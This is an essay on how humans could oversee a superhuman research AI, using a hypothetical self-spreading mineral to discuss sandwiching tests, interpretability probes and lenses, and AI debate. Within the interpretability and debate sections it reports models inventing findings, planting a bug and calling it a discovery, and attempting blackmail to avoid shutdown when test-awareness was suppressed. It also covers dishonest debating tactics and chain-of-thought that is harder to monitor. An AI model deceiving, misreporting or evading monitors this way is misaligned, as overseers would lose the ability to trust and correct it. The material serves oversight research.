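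Auditors who begin with the system's verdict on the mineral could make the same mistake. They might confirm that the phase is hard, cheap and free of toxic elements, and become surer with each confirmation that it belongs under "permitted". Overseers could ask auditors to record their own verdict before they see the system's. This precaution takes little effort, but the evidence for it is modest. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people working with an AI system did worse if it showed its answer before they had tried the problem. In the second experiment, ten people who did the research without any AI answer scored about the same on average as those who had one, although two of the ten outscored all 106 freelancers.

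Researchers still use the sandwich design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, where people who lack the expertise to specify a product fully must steer a model that writes its requirements. The paper measures success by how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve.

### From questions experts can mark to questions nobody can

Suppose a team of overseers passes a sandwiching test on prohibitions. They know little biology, but they use some method to catch nearly all of a system's wrong permissions, as biologists confirm afterwards. The test shows that the method can close that gap in knowledge. To rely on the method for the mineral, the overseers must also assume that *s* stays about the same when no human expert knows the answer. The test cannot check that assumption, because it can only include questions that someone can mark.

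There is reason to expect a lower value. Many people caught the chatbot's errors because it contradicted itself, and Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or on one that deceives competently. A research system's account of the new phase may be coherent and contain nothing that corresponds to copying, so the overseers could question it for a week without finding a contradiction.

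Failing the test would be more informative than passing it. If overseers miss hazards that any toxicologist would recognise, they have little reason to expect to catch hazards unknown to toxicology. Theorists have proved a related asymmetry, in which overseers can confirm violations but not safety.

Researchers could make a pass more informative by running the same test with overseers who have school, undergraduate and postgraduate training, and seeing how *s* changes as the system's advantage grows. If *s* fell steadily, they could estimate where it would become too small to be useful. If *s* held steady, they would have better grounds for relying on the method a little beyond the reach of experts, but still no guarantee that it would work for a discovery that requires entirely new concepts.

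The history of science could also provide test cases. Overseers who knew only the chemistry of 1990 could apply a rule written in the terms of that time to later discoveries, and present-day chemists could check their decisions. But a current AI model has read about those discoveries and how they turned out. A model trained only on older writing would avoid this problem, but it might be too weak a scientist to stand in for a superhuman one.

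Specialists can sometimes rule out a wrong answer even when nobody can give the right one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) develops this idea for questions that cross several fields and that no single expert can answer, using the specialists' partial verdicts to estimate a system's performance and to train it. A geologist might not know whether the mineral counts as self-copying, but if she saw that loose grains would alter the surrounding rock, she could reject "permitted" without choosing between the other two classes. People can mark more answers this way, provided that the danger falls within some specialist's field.

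### Near misses and second chances

Overseers can learn from small harms and near misses before a serious accident if the same cause produces small harms before large ones, somebody traces those harms to the method, and there is still time to act. The ritonavir case only partly met these conditions, because the failed tests came too late to save the original capsules.

Something that multiplies can leave even less time. Suppose one gram of the new mineral phase escapes, the converted mass doubles every month, and nobody notices until it reaches 1,000 tonnes, 30 months later. In the next ten months, it grows to about a million tonnes. If overseers spend those ten months, a quarter of the total time, arguing about the cause, nearly all of the damage will happen while they argue.

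A record with no releases is also weak evidence. If a laboratory has handled the phase for 36 months without recording a release, the risk could still be as high as about 8% a month by the rule of 3/*n*. That figure assumes that the laboratory would have noticed any release. Without suitable instruments it might not have, and the record would then be very little evidence of safety.

Another reply is that people can reverse many wrong permissions. Overseers then need not catch the error before any harm occurs, but somebody still has to examine the case and recognise the mistake. Reversal works best when stopping the method also stops the harm and nothing dangerous remains. A laboratory can abandon a synthesis and destroy its samples, but it cannot recall a published recipe from everyone who has saved a copy. OpenAI quickly withdrew three faulty mathematics manuscripts, but this would have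 achieved much less if the manuscripts had contained correct instructions for something dangerous.

Overseers can therefore tolerate more wrong permissions among methods whose products and instructions stay in the laboratory and cannot spread, and concentrate their audits on when something is about to leave. For the mineral, this means auditing before anyone takes a sample out of its sealed container. Auditors would still have to recognise what a loose grain could do.

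## Reading the classification from inside the system

Auditors who have only the system's report on the mineral may find nothing wrong with it. Interpretability offers them a way to examine the calculation behind the report as well. As a neural network processes a description of a method, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which researchers can record, search for patterns and alter. If overseers could read the classification from the activations, they would depend less on the system's honesty and on their own understanding of the chemistry.

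They would need to establish four things before relying on such a reading:

| Requirement | What it means for the mineral | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the system represents the forbidden category | Some pattern in the activations corresponds to making more of one's own kind outside containment | Linear probes and sparse autoencoders |
| Cause: that category, and not a surface cue, produces the verdict | Altering the pattern alters the verdict, while exchanging "crystal" for "microbe" does not | Interventions on activations |
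| Transfer: the category works the same way in the new field | The pattern that responds to microbes also responds to grains that convert rock | The same pattern, tested on cases from other fields |
| Completeness: the report omits no hazard that the system has recognised | Nothing inside the system indicates spreading when the report says "permitted" | Readouts of unspoken concepts and the written chain of thought |

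### Finding a category with a probe

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for a category. Researchers collect examples that belong to it and examples that don't, and record the activations *z* that each one produces. They then fit a list of weights *w* so that the score *w*·*z* is high for the first group and low for the second. Scoring a new case with the probe takes very little computation.

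In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small language model. They used 4,046 training examples and tested the probe on 3,850 others from different datasets. To make wording a poor guide to intent, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. They also made some alarming text harmless, for example by asking the model only to repeat it in capitals. The test used jailbreaks and harmless alterations that had not appeared in training.

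On this unfamiliar data, the probe had a 99.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about harmful intent that a probe could find even when the wording was misleading. This is encouraging because many systems refuse routine biology based on its vocabulary, and their activations may still distinguish it from real hazards.

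However, the result depended on careful preparation of the data. In an early version, some harmless examples were questions while every harmful one was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this difference. They call a pattern that works only on data like the training set a spurious correlation, and one that still works on unfamiliar data a true signal. More test cases from the same collection would not have shown which of these the probe had learned. Similarly, if all the forbidden examples in the overseers' training set were alive or had moving parts, a probe could learn to detect life and machinery and still pass every test they set.

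### Categories that nobody labelled

A probe can find only what its trainers ask for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

*z* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature, meaning a fixed direction in the activations, and each *a* is the strength of that feature on a given input. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers try to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The autoencoder needs no labels to learn its features, so it might reveal a category that the overseers did not know to look for. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites an argument that discovering unknown concepts is a better use of the method than acting on known ones.

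The autoencoders did worse than the plain probe at detecting harmful intent. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. No single feature could separate even the training examples well. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoders were losing relevant information.

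The team could not tell why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoders may not have learned the right concepts. Either explanation would matter for a prohibition on self-copying outside containment. That rule combines ideas about copying, artefacts and boundaries, so even a perfect feature for copying would give overseers only part of it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Autoencoders sometimes performed best on an individual dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods were also about as good at exposing spurious correlations, the task for which the DeepMind team had found autoencoders most useful. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, replies that such evaluations mostly used clearly defined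 tasks, good labels and test data close to the training data. This objection applies less to the DeepMind experiment, which deliberately used unfamiliar jailbreaks and datasets.

### Whether a category carries over to new cases

Scientific models give a more direct test of transfer, because some of them learn from raw biological data rather than from what people have written about it. Evo 2, for example, was trained on the DNA of organisms across all domains of life. Its developers reported an autoencoder feature that responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome, although nobody had taught the model that category.

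*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tests the same feature on a separate set of genomes. In some genomes the feature was active in the prophage regions and quiet elsewhere. In others it produced a noisy signal or responded sparsely in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier built on Evo 2. That is respectable for a category found without labels, but an overseer who had seen only the genomes where the feature worked would have trusted it too much, and would have needed known prophages to discover the mistake.

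A model can also represent one part of a science much better than another. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. The models' features reflected a good deal of organised biology but very little about how genes control one another. A prohibition usually concerns what a thing will cause, but a research system that represents crystal structures in detail might still represent little about how one crystal changes its neighbours.

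People can sometimes extract something new from such models and verify it independently. Goodfire reports that an AI model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in blood samples relied mainly on the lengths of the DNA fragments. The company built a simple classifier from that finding and says it generalised better to an independent group of patients than the types of biomarker already reported in the literature. The researchers could check the classifier against diagnoses that doctors had already made, but the overseers of the mineral have no established answers to check against.

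Naming features is difficult when people cannot read a model's inputs and outputs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this problem for a model that predicts protein structures. A language model proposes a biological label for each feature, and the researchers turn the label into a testable prediction. For instance, a feature labelled as a binding site should be active at other binding sites. The researchers also tried a shortcut that reduced the number of evaluations needed to find each interpretable feature by a factor of about 4.4, but it found only slightly more than half of these features. The shortcut is therefore better suited to scientists looking for discoveries than to overseers who have to show that nothing is missing.

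### Changing the activations to find the cause

A category can be present in the activations without affecting the verdict. To find out whether it does, researchers strengthen, remove, or replace a concept in the activations while the network is running and see whether the verdict changes.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, strengthened concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. For each strategic theme, they used a set of 100 puzzles to find a corresponding direction in AlphaZero's activations. When they moved the activations slightly in that direction, AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles on that theme. The directions that identified their theme most accurately on unseen positions also produced the largest improvement. This suggests AlphaZero was using these concepts to choose its moves.

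Gurnee and colleagues carried out more detailed experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, which shows the words that a model's activations dispose it to say. Let *h* be the activations at some layer, and *h*′ the activations at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next word. The lens uses

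*J* = the average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

which measures how a small change in *h* affects *h*′ at the same point in the text or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. These often name something the model is working with but has not written.

For example, the researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone, the answer changed from eight to six. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

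Another experiment shows why overseers should not assume that a word appearing in the lens caused the model's output. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

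They also split the representation of each concept into the part that the lens could express and the rest. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. A probe might therefore find a concept in activations that have little effect on the model's answers.

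Overseers could adapt these experiments to a prohibition. They would replace "spreads" with "inert" while the system classified a microbe, and check that the verdict changed. They would then replace "microbe" with "crystal" but keep "spreads", and check that the verdict stayed the same. If the second replacement turned "forbidden" into "permitted", the system would be classifying by the type of thing rather than by what it does. Overseers could learn this without knowing the correct class of any new method.

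A failed exchange is harder to interpret, because an unchanged verdict could mean either that the category does not matter or that the exchange missed it. In a related experiment, failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Routine tasks such as continuing a passage largely bypassed the concepts in the lens, so a research system that had classified thousands of methods might also come to classify them largely without those concepts. The method is even less developed for scientific models. Goodfire, which worked on Evo 2 with its developers, said attempts to guide DNA generation by altering features were at an early stage.

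### Recognised hazards that the report leaves out

The lens can also reveal what a model has recognised but not reported. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for research news and received fabricated results. Its answer left them out and described invented findings instead, but the lens had shown "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results. In another test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything about deception. In a third example, a protein's function appeared in the lens when the model had seen only the raw sequence. A similar reading might show that an agent had recognised a toxin hidden in a data file, even if it carried on without mentioning it.

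Overseers might also use the lens to check whether a system behaves well only because it recognises a test. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented situation where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the activations, that share fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds. Overseers who test a research system with invented hazards could suppress the same kinds of words and see whether its classifications change.

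Showing that nothing is missing is much harder than showing an omission. The lens can show only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues offer ways to extend it to phrases but expect that others can improve them. Some of the readouts made no sense to them, and those from roughly the first third of the network were mostly noise. If the system has invented a quantity that determines how fast the new phase spreads, that quantity may have no name in any language. "Spreads" might then be missing from the readouts because the system had not recognised the danger, or because it represented the danger in a form the lens cannot show.

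### Reading the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read this chain of thought without a probe or access to the activations. A research system might write that loose grains would convert the surrounding rock, decide that the project was still ordinary materials science, and leave the grains out of its report. A reader could notice the omission without labelled examples, if the system used words the reader understood.

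But a model does not have to write down everything it works out. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49 directly. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, so the model did all three steps without writing them down. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the system has recognised no hazard, especially if recognising one takes only a few steps.

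This source of evidence may also be getting worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is better aligned overall, and concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

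Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety experts feared other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not think it had necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on reading activations with probes, which again requires labelled examples.

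### A probe needs labels from the new field

Overseers can train a probe only on cases they already know how to label, as with a reporter. This limit matters even if the probe works perfectly on those cases. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the system's activations contain two quantities. One, *r*, is 1 for anything that makes more of its own kind from its surroundings. The other, *g*, is 1 for anything that carries instructions for its own assembly. Microbes and self-building robots have *r* = *g* = 1, while quartz and steel beams have *r* = *g* = 0.

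Probes that score *r*, *g*, or the average of the two will all separate these examples without error. The self-converting mineral has *r* = 1 and *g* = 0, so the three probes give it scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. The correct category is present in the activations, but the overseers cannot tell which probe has found it. A probe might also have found the system's estimate of what its overseers would conclude, which is the answer a human simulator gives.

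Better examples would help. A fire makes more fire from whatever it burns but carries no instructions, and a mule carries a genome but almost never has offspring. These two cases would separate *r* from *g* if the overseers trained a probe on the narrower question of whether something makes more of its own kind. But the overseers would think of including them only if they already suspected that the distinction mattered.

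Labels can be scarce in well-studied sciences too. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that, as of 2025, a standard database listed only about 350 motifs, which are short patterns in proteins that perform particular functions. Identifying one takes laborious experiments, and models trained on the known motifs inherit the biases of the list. A field that a research system has just created would have no labeled examples.

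Overseers may need very few labels. Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero that represented particular chess pieces, and about ten labelled positions were often enough to nearly match the accuracy of the full set. The Jacobian lens needs no labelled hazards, because it starts from the model's vocabulary. Exchanging "microbe" for "crystal" tests whether the system is consistent, so overseers can use this test on a method whose correct class they don't know. If human categories tend to survive in new ontologies, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, a few old examples might identify the right direction in the new field.

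### Teaching people the system's concepts

A more ambitious reply is that overseers could learn the system's new concepts and then apply the prohibition themselves. Schut and colleagues have the best evidence that this is sometimes possible. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's activations without asking people to label any positions. When AlphaZero plans a move, it compares the line of play it prefers with others that it rejects. For each comparison, the researchers looked for a direction *v* satisfying

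*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. They chose the direction that used as few of the activations as possible. AlphaZero's own preferences thus took the place of human labels.

Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves on positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept a concept if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then compared activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with activations from as many positions in human games. They removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not explain them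 consistently better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42%, and from 38 to 44%. Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Together, they answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward.

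The players' comments suggest that they learned more than a list of moves. One explained how a bishop move provoked a pawn advance that weakened the opponent's position several moves later. That player went from solving none of four puzzles on the concept to solving two of four. Teaching apparently failed for another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. A player who had found AlphaZero's move before the lesson missed it on a new puzzle afterwards.

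The experiment was small, and some of the improvement could have come from general practice or from a difference in difficulty between the puzzles before and after the lesson. The pupils were among the best chess players in the world, learning a game whose rules they had known since childhood, and the researchers taught only concepts that had survived heavy filtering. Nobody knows how many of AlphaZero's other concepts a grandmaster could learn. Still, the result shows that people can learn something from the inside of a superhuman system. Overseers who learned what makes the new phase spread would no longer have to guess what the report implied.

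### What labels would still have to settle

None of these methods has yet shown that a forbidden category means the same thing in a new field. Ten labels were enough for chess pieces, which are simple and precisely defined, but may not be enough for "copies itself outside containment". The lens experiments used questions with known answers, such as the number of legs on an ant. For a new discovery, overseers could replace "spreads" with "inert" and see the verdict change, but the system might be applying "spreads" only to living things. The category would then cause the verdict in every case where it was active, but it would not be active for the mineral.

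Teaching has a similar weakness. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games, but a grandmaster who learned one of its mistakes would also have been marked correct. If the research system has misunderstood what counts as containment, overseers who learn its concept of containment will learn the misunderstanding too, and might then agree with its classification more confidently than before.

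Researchers could use sandwiching to test whether a probe transfers between fields. They would train it on hazards in biology, apply it to materials science, and ask materials scientists to grade its findings. They could then repeat the causal experiments in both fields to see whether the same direction in the activations controlled the verdict. Even if the probe passes these tests, overseers of the mineral should give more weight to an alarm from the probe than to the absence of one. If the probe detects "spreads" but the report lists the mineral as "permitted", they can test that specific claim with a grain and some rock in a sealed box. If the probe detects nothing, the mineral may be safe, or the probe may have learned to recognise only microbes and machines.

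## Having AI systems argue the case before human judges

When a probe finds nothing, overseers could use help from someone who understands the mineral and has a reason to point out its dangers. Debate gives that role to a second AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train systems whose answers people can't judge unaided. Overseers could also use it to check a single classification, such as the research system's verdict that the mineral is permitted.

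### How a debate works

The judge asks two equally capable systems a question, and each states its answer. Nobody assigns them sides, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which system gave the more useful true information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If each system attacks its opponent's weakest point, the judge can decide from one short line of argument without seeing a full comparison of the two places.

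"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when the two programs took turns choosing them and the dishonest program had to name its wrong digit in advance. When the dishonest program could change its answer, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. Overseers could likewise make a research system commit to its classification before a debate begins. Judging the experiment was easier than judging a debate about new science, because neither program could lie about what a pixel looked like.

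### The complexity theorem and its judge

Irving and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about what a limited judge can learn from unlimited debaters. The judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system supplies a piece of evidence *x* and *H* checks it, they can settle any question in the class NP, where a "yes" always has a proof that is quick to check. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" when

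∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

The formula means that the first system has a statement that survives every possible reply. With more rounds, the formula gains more alternating terms. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

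For example, suppose a system states how many primes there are below about a million. It must also state how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check some additions and test that number, although counting all the primes would have been far beyond the judge's ability.

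The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies *H* without mistakes. It also allows an *H* chosen to suit the problem, but overseers can't choose how human judgment works. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy. They worry that people may stick to what they already believe, that some arguments will depend on concepts the judge can't understand, and that a stronger debater could tell lies its opponent can't refute. Two copies of one system would be equally strong, but might make the same mistake.

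A judge may still be able to check a step without knowing what its terms mean. If both systems agree that every phase with property *P* converts its neighbours, and that the new phase has property *P*, a judge who doesn't know what *P* is can conclude that the new phase converts its neighbours. Irving and colleagues give a similar example from abstract mathematics, and expect it to leave readers uneasy. A judge who doesn't understand the terms could easily miss a hidden flaw, and must then rely on the other debater to point it out.

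### From the mineral to one box of damp rock

Suppose the research system answers "permitted" and its opponent answers "forbidden", arguing that a loose grain would convert ordinary rock. The research system replies that the energy barrier is too high for that at everyday temperatures. The overseers can't assess an energy barrier. The opponent accepts the figure for dry rock, but claims that a thin film of water lowers the barrier enough for the conversion to spread. The research system denies this.

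The dispute is now about something an instrument can measure. A technician seals one grain in a box of damp rock, and both systems predict whether the rock's X-ray pattern will contain the lines of the new phase after a month. After the month, an overseer compares the pattern with two reference patterns and can see which system was right without understanding lattice arrangements.

In a debate, the opponent has a reason to say which box would expose the danger. Without one, overseers could still have run a box experiment, but they might have used dry rock and learned nothing.

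Without the box, the debate would be much less useful. Irving and colleagues observe that it is pointless to debate how a coin landed if nobody can reveal the coin. If the test were too dangerous, or the conversion took a century, the overseers would have two fluent accounts of a film of water and no way to choose between them. Chance is also a problem, because the halving method works for a simulation only if each step has one possible outcome. If the steps are random, a dishonest debater can describe a chain of events in which each step is plausible but the whole chain is extremely improbable. Crystal growth starts partly by chance, so a system defending the mineral could describe a long series of occasions when growth could have started but happened not to.

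### When the facts are agreed and the rule is not

Even if the X-ray pattern shows that the damp rock has converted, the two systems can still disagree about whether that counts as copying, and another box would not help the overseers choose between them. The judges in the paroxetine case were in the same position once they accepted that the crystals converted.

The next stage of the debate depends on which standard the overseers have chosen. Under the harm standard, the systems can argue about whether converted rock crumbles, which is another question for the laboratory. Under the wording standard, they can only offer readings of "copy" and "artefact", and the overseers have to decide which reading is better. Two separate debates would therefore help, one about what the mineral does and another about what the rule covers under a named standard. In a single debate, a system losing the argument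 about water could switch to arguing about the meaning of "copy".

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. Dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements early on and later claimed whichever meaning suited them. The researchers' remedy, cross-examination, is to save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. In the mineral debate, the opponent could ask the saved copy whether a growing crystal counts as copying. The overseers could then see whether its answer contradicts what the research system says later.

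A debate also needs to be able to end in "undetermined". Irving and colleagues would have judges reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the admission is justified. Its opponent could win by finding a fact or a phrase in the rule that settles the question. Overseers would soon notice if every debate ended in "undetermined", but they might miss a case where both systems argued confidently about a question the rule left open.

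### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several dishonest tactics, but not for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the false step. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a large number has factors without finding any of them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none by dividing the possible factors into intervals and asserting that each interval is empty. The honest debater knows that one of these assertions is false, but identifying it would mean finding a factor, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time for large enough numbers. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more troubled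 by the physics debates, where, for every question they had been studying, they could construct flawed arguments that looked just like honest ones.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In two examples that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of the argument already took about 30 steps. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

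In the mineral case, the research system might list 1,000 combinations of temperature, moisture, pressure and impurity, and claim that the grain is harmless in each. Its opponent has learned from many similar materials that a phase like this will spread under some combination, but it can't identify which. If the phase spreads under exactly one, an overseer who tests 100 combinations at random has only a 10% chance of finding it. An honest defence of a harmless mineral would include the same list and meet the same vague objection.

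Barnes and Christiano trace the difficulty to knowledge that comes from seeing many examples, as when an experienced chemist distrusts a compound before she can say why. Debate is much better at checking knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, because a debater can set out the steps. Barnes and Christiano argue that human experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they couldn't prove to a layperson in any reasonable time. A research system trained on millions of crystal structures might have learned a good deal about the mineral from examples in this way.

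### Asking one side for probabilities

A debater can avoid the trap by writing out the whole argument in terms a person can judge, so that any flaw can be found. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward even with limited computing power. The written argument is long, because the system has to justify every part, including parts that nobody will dispute.

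*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the argument short by giving the two systems different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two systems repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim that a person can judge. At each stage, the prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction.

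Suppose the research system is the prover, and it divides its 1,000 combinations into ten groups of 100. The estimator believes that exactly one group contains a combination in which the grain spreads, but can't tell which, so it gives each group a 90% chance of being harmless and a 0% chance that all ten are. If the prover can't tell which group is bad either, it will probably choose a harmless one, and can show only that the estimator was off by ten percentage points. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

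Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument meets two conditions:

- The prover can answer every subclaim that might come up.
- The argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion.

An estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even if neither condition holds. If each step has only a few subclaims, the estimator doesn't need much more computing power than the prover. The number of subclaims at each step, *q*, matters because the bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor 2^(3*q*). That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

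Stability has an exact definition. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρε*

and a smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. In this case *ρ* is 4. An argument that works only if all ten of its subclaims are true has a *ρ* of 10, because an error in any one of them is enough to sink it.

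The defence of the mineral has the second form, since the grain must be harmless in every group. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the protocol takes less work than checking the entire argument, but only for cases where *ρ* is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each step, and here both are 10. The opponent's task is far easier, because a single box of converted rock proves that the mineral can spread. If an honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if the claim is true. When a system is seeking permission, this produces more wrong bans and fewer wrong permissions.

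One reason for caution about the safety result is that it assumes human judgment is right in the last round. Another is that it limits the prover's reward only on average over a range of questions, so a prover that did badly overall could still win with a false claim about the mineral. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. The revised definition considers how likely each subclaim is to change on its own, where the earlier one used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

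### Experiments with human judges

The results of the newest experiment with people are modest, but more encouraging than the theory might suggest. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Some participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words to defend its assigned statement. For comparison, others questioned a single adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

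| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate improved people's answers, but the single adviser did not. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, though, so part of its gain could have come from people with weak opinions changing their minds at random. The group's percentages appear to represent 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 people had guessed, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven.

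For the third row, Carro and colleagues asked about a different part of the same topic after the debate. They write that the benefit carried over, but the result was not statistically significant, and the plausible range for accuracy after the debate was 49% to 67%. Overseers would badly want the benefit to carry over, because if a debate about the mineral taught them only about the mineral, they would need another debate for every new method.

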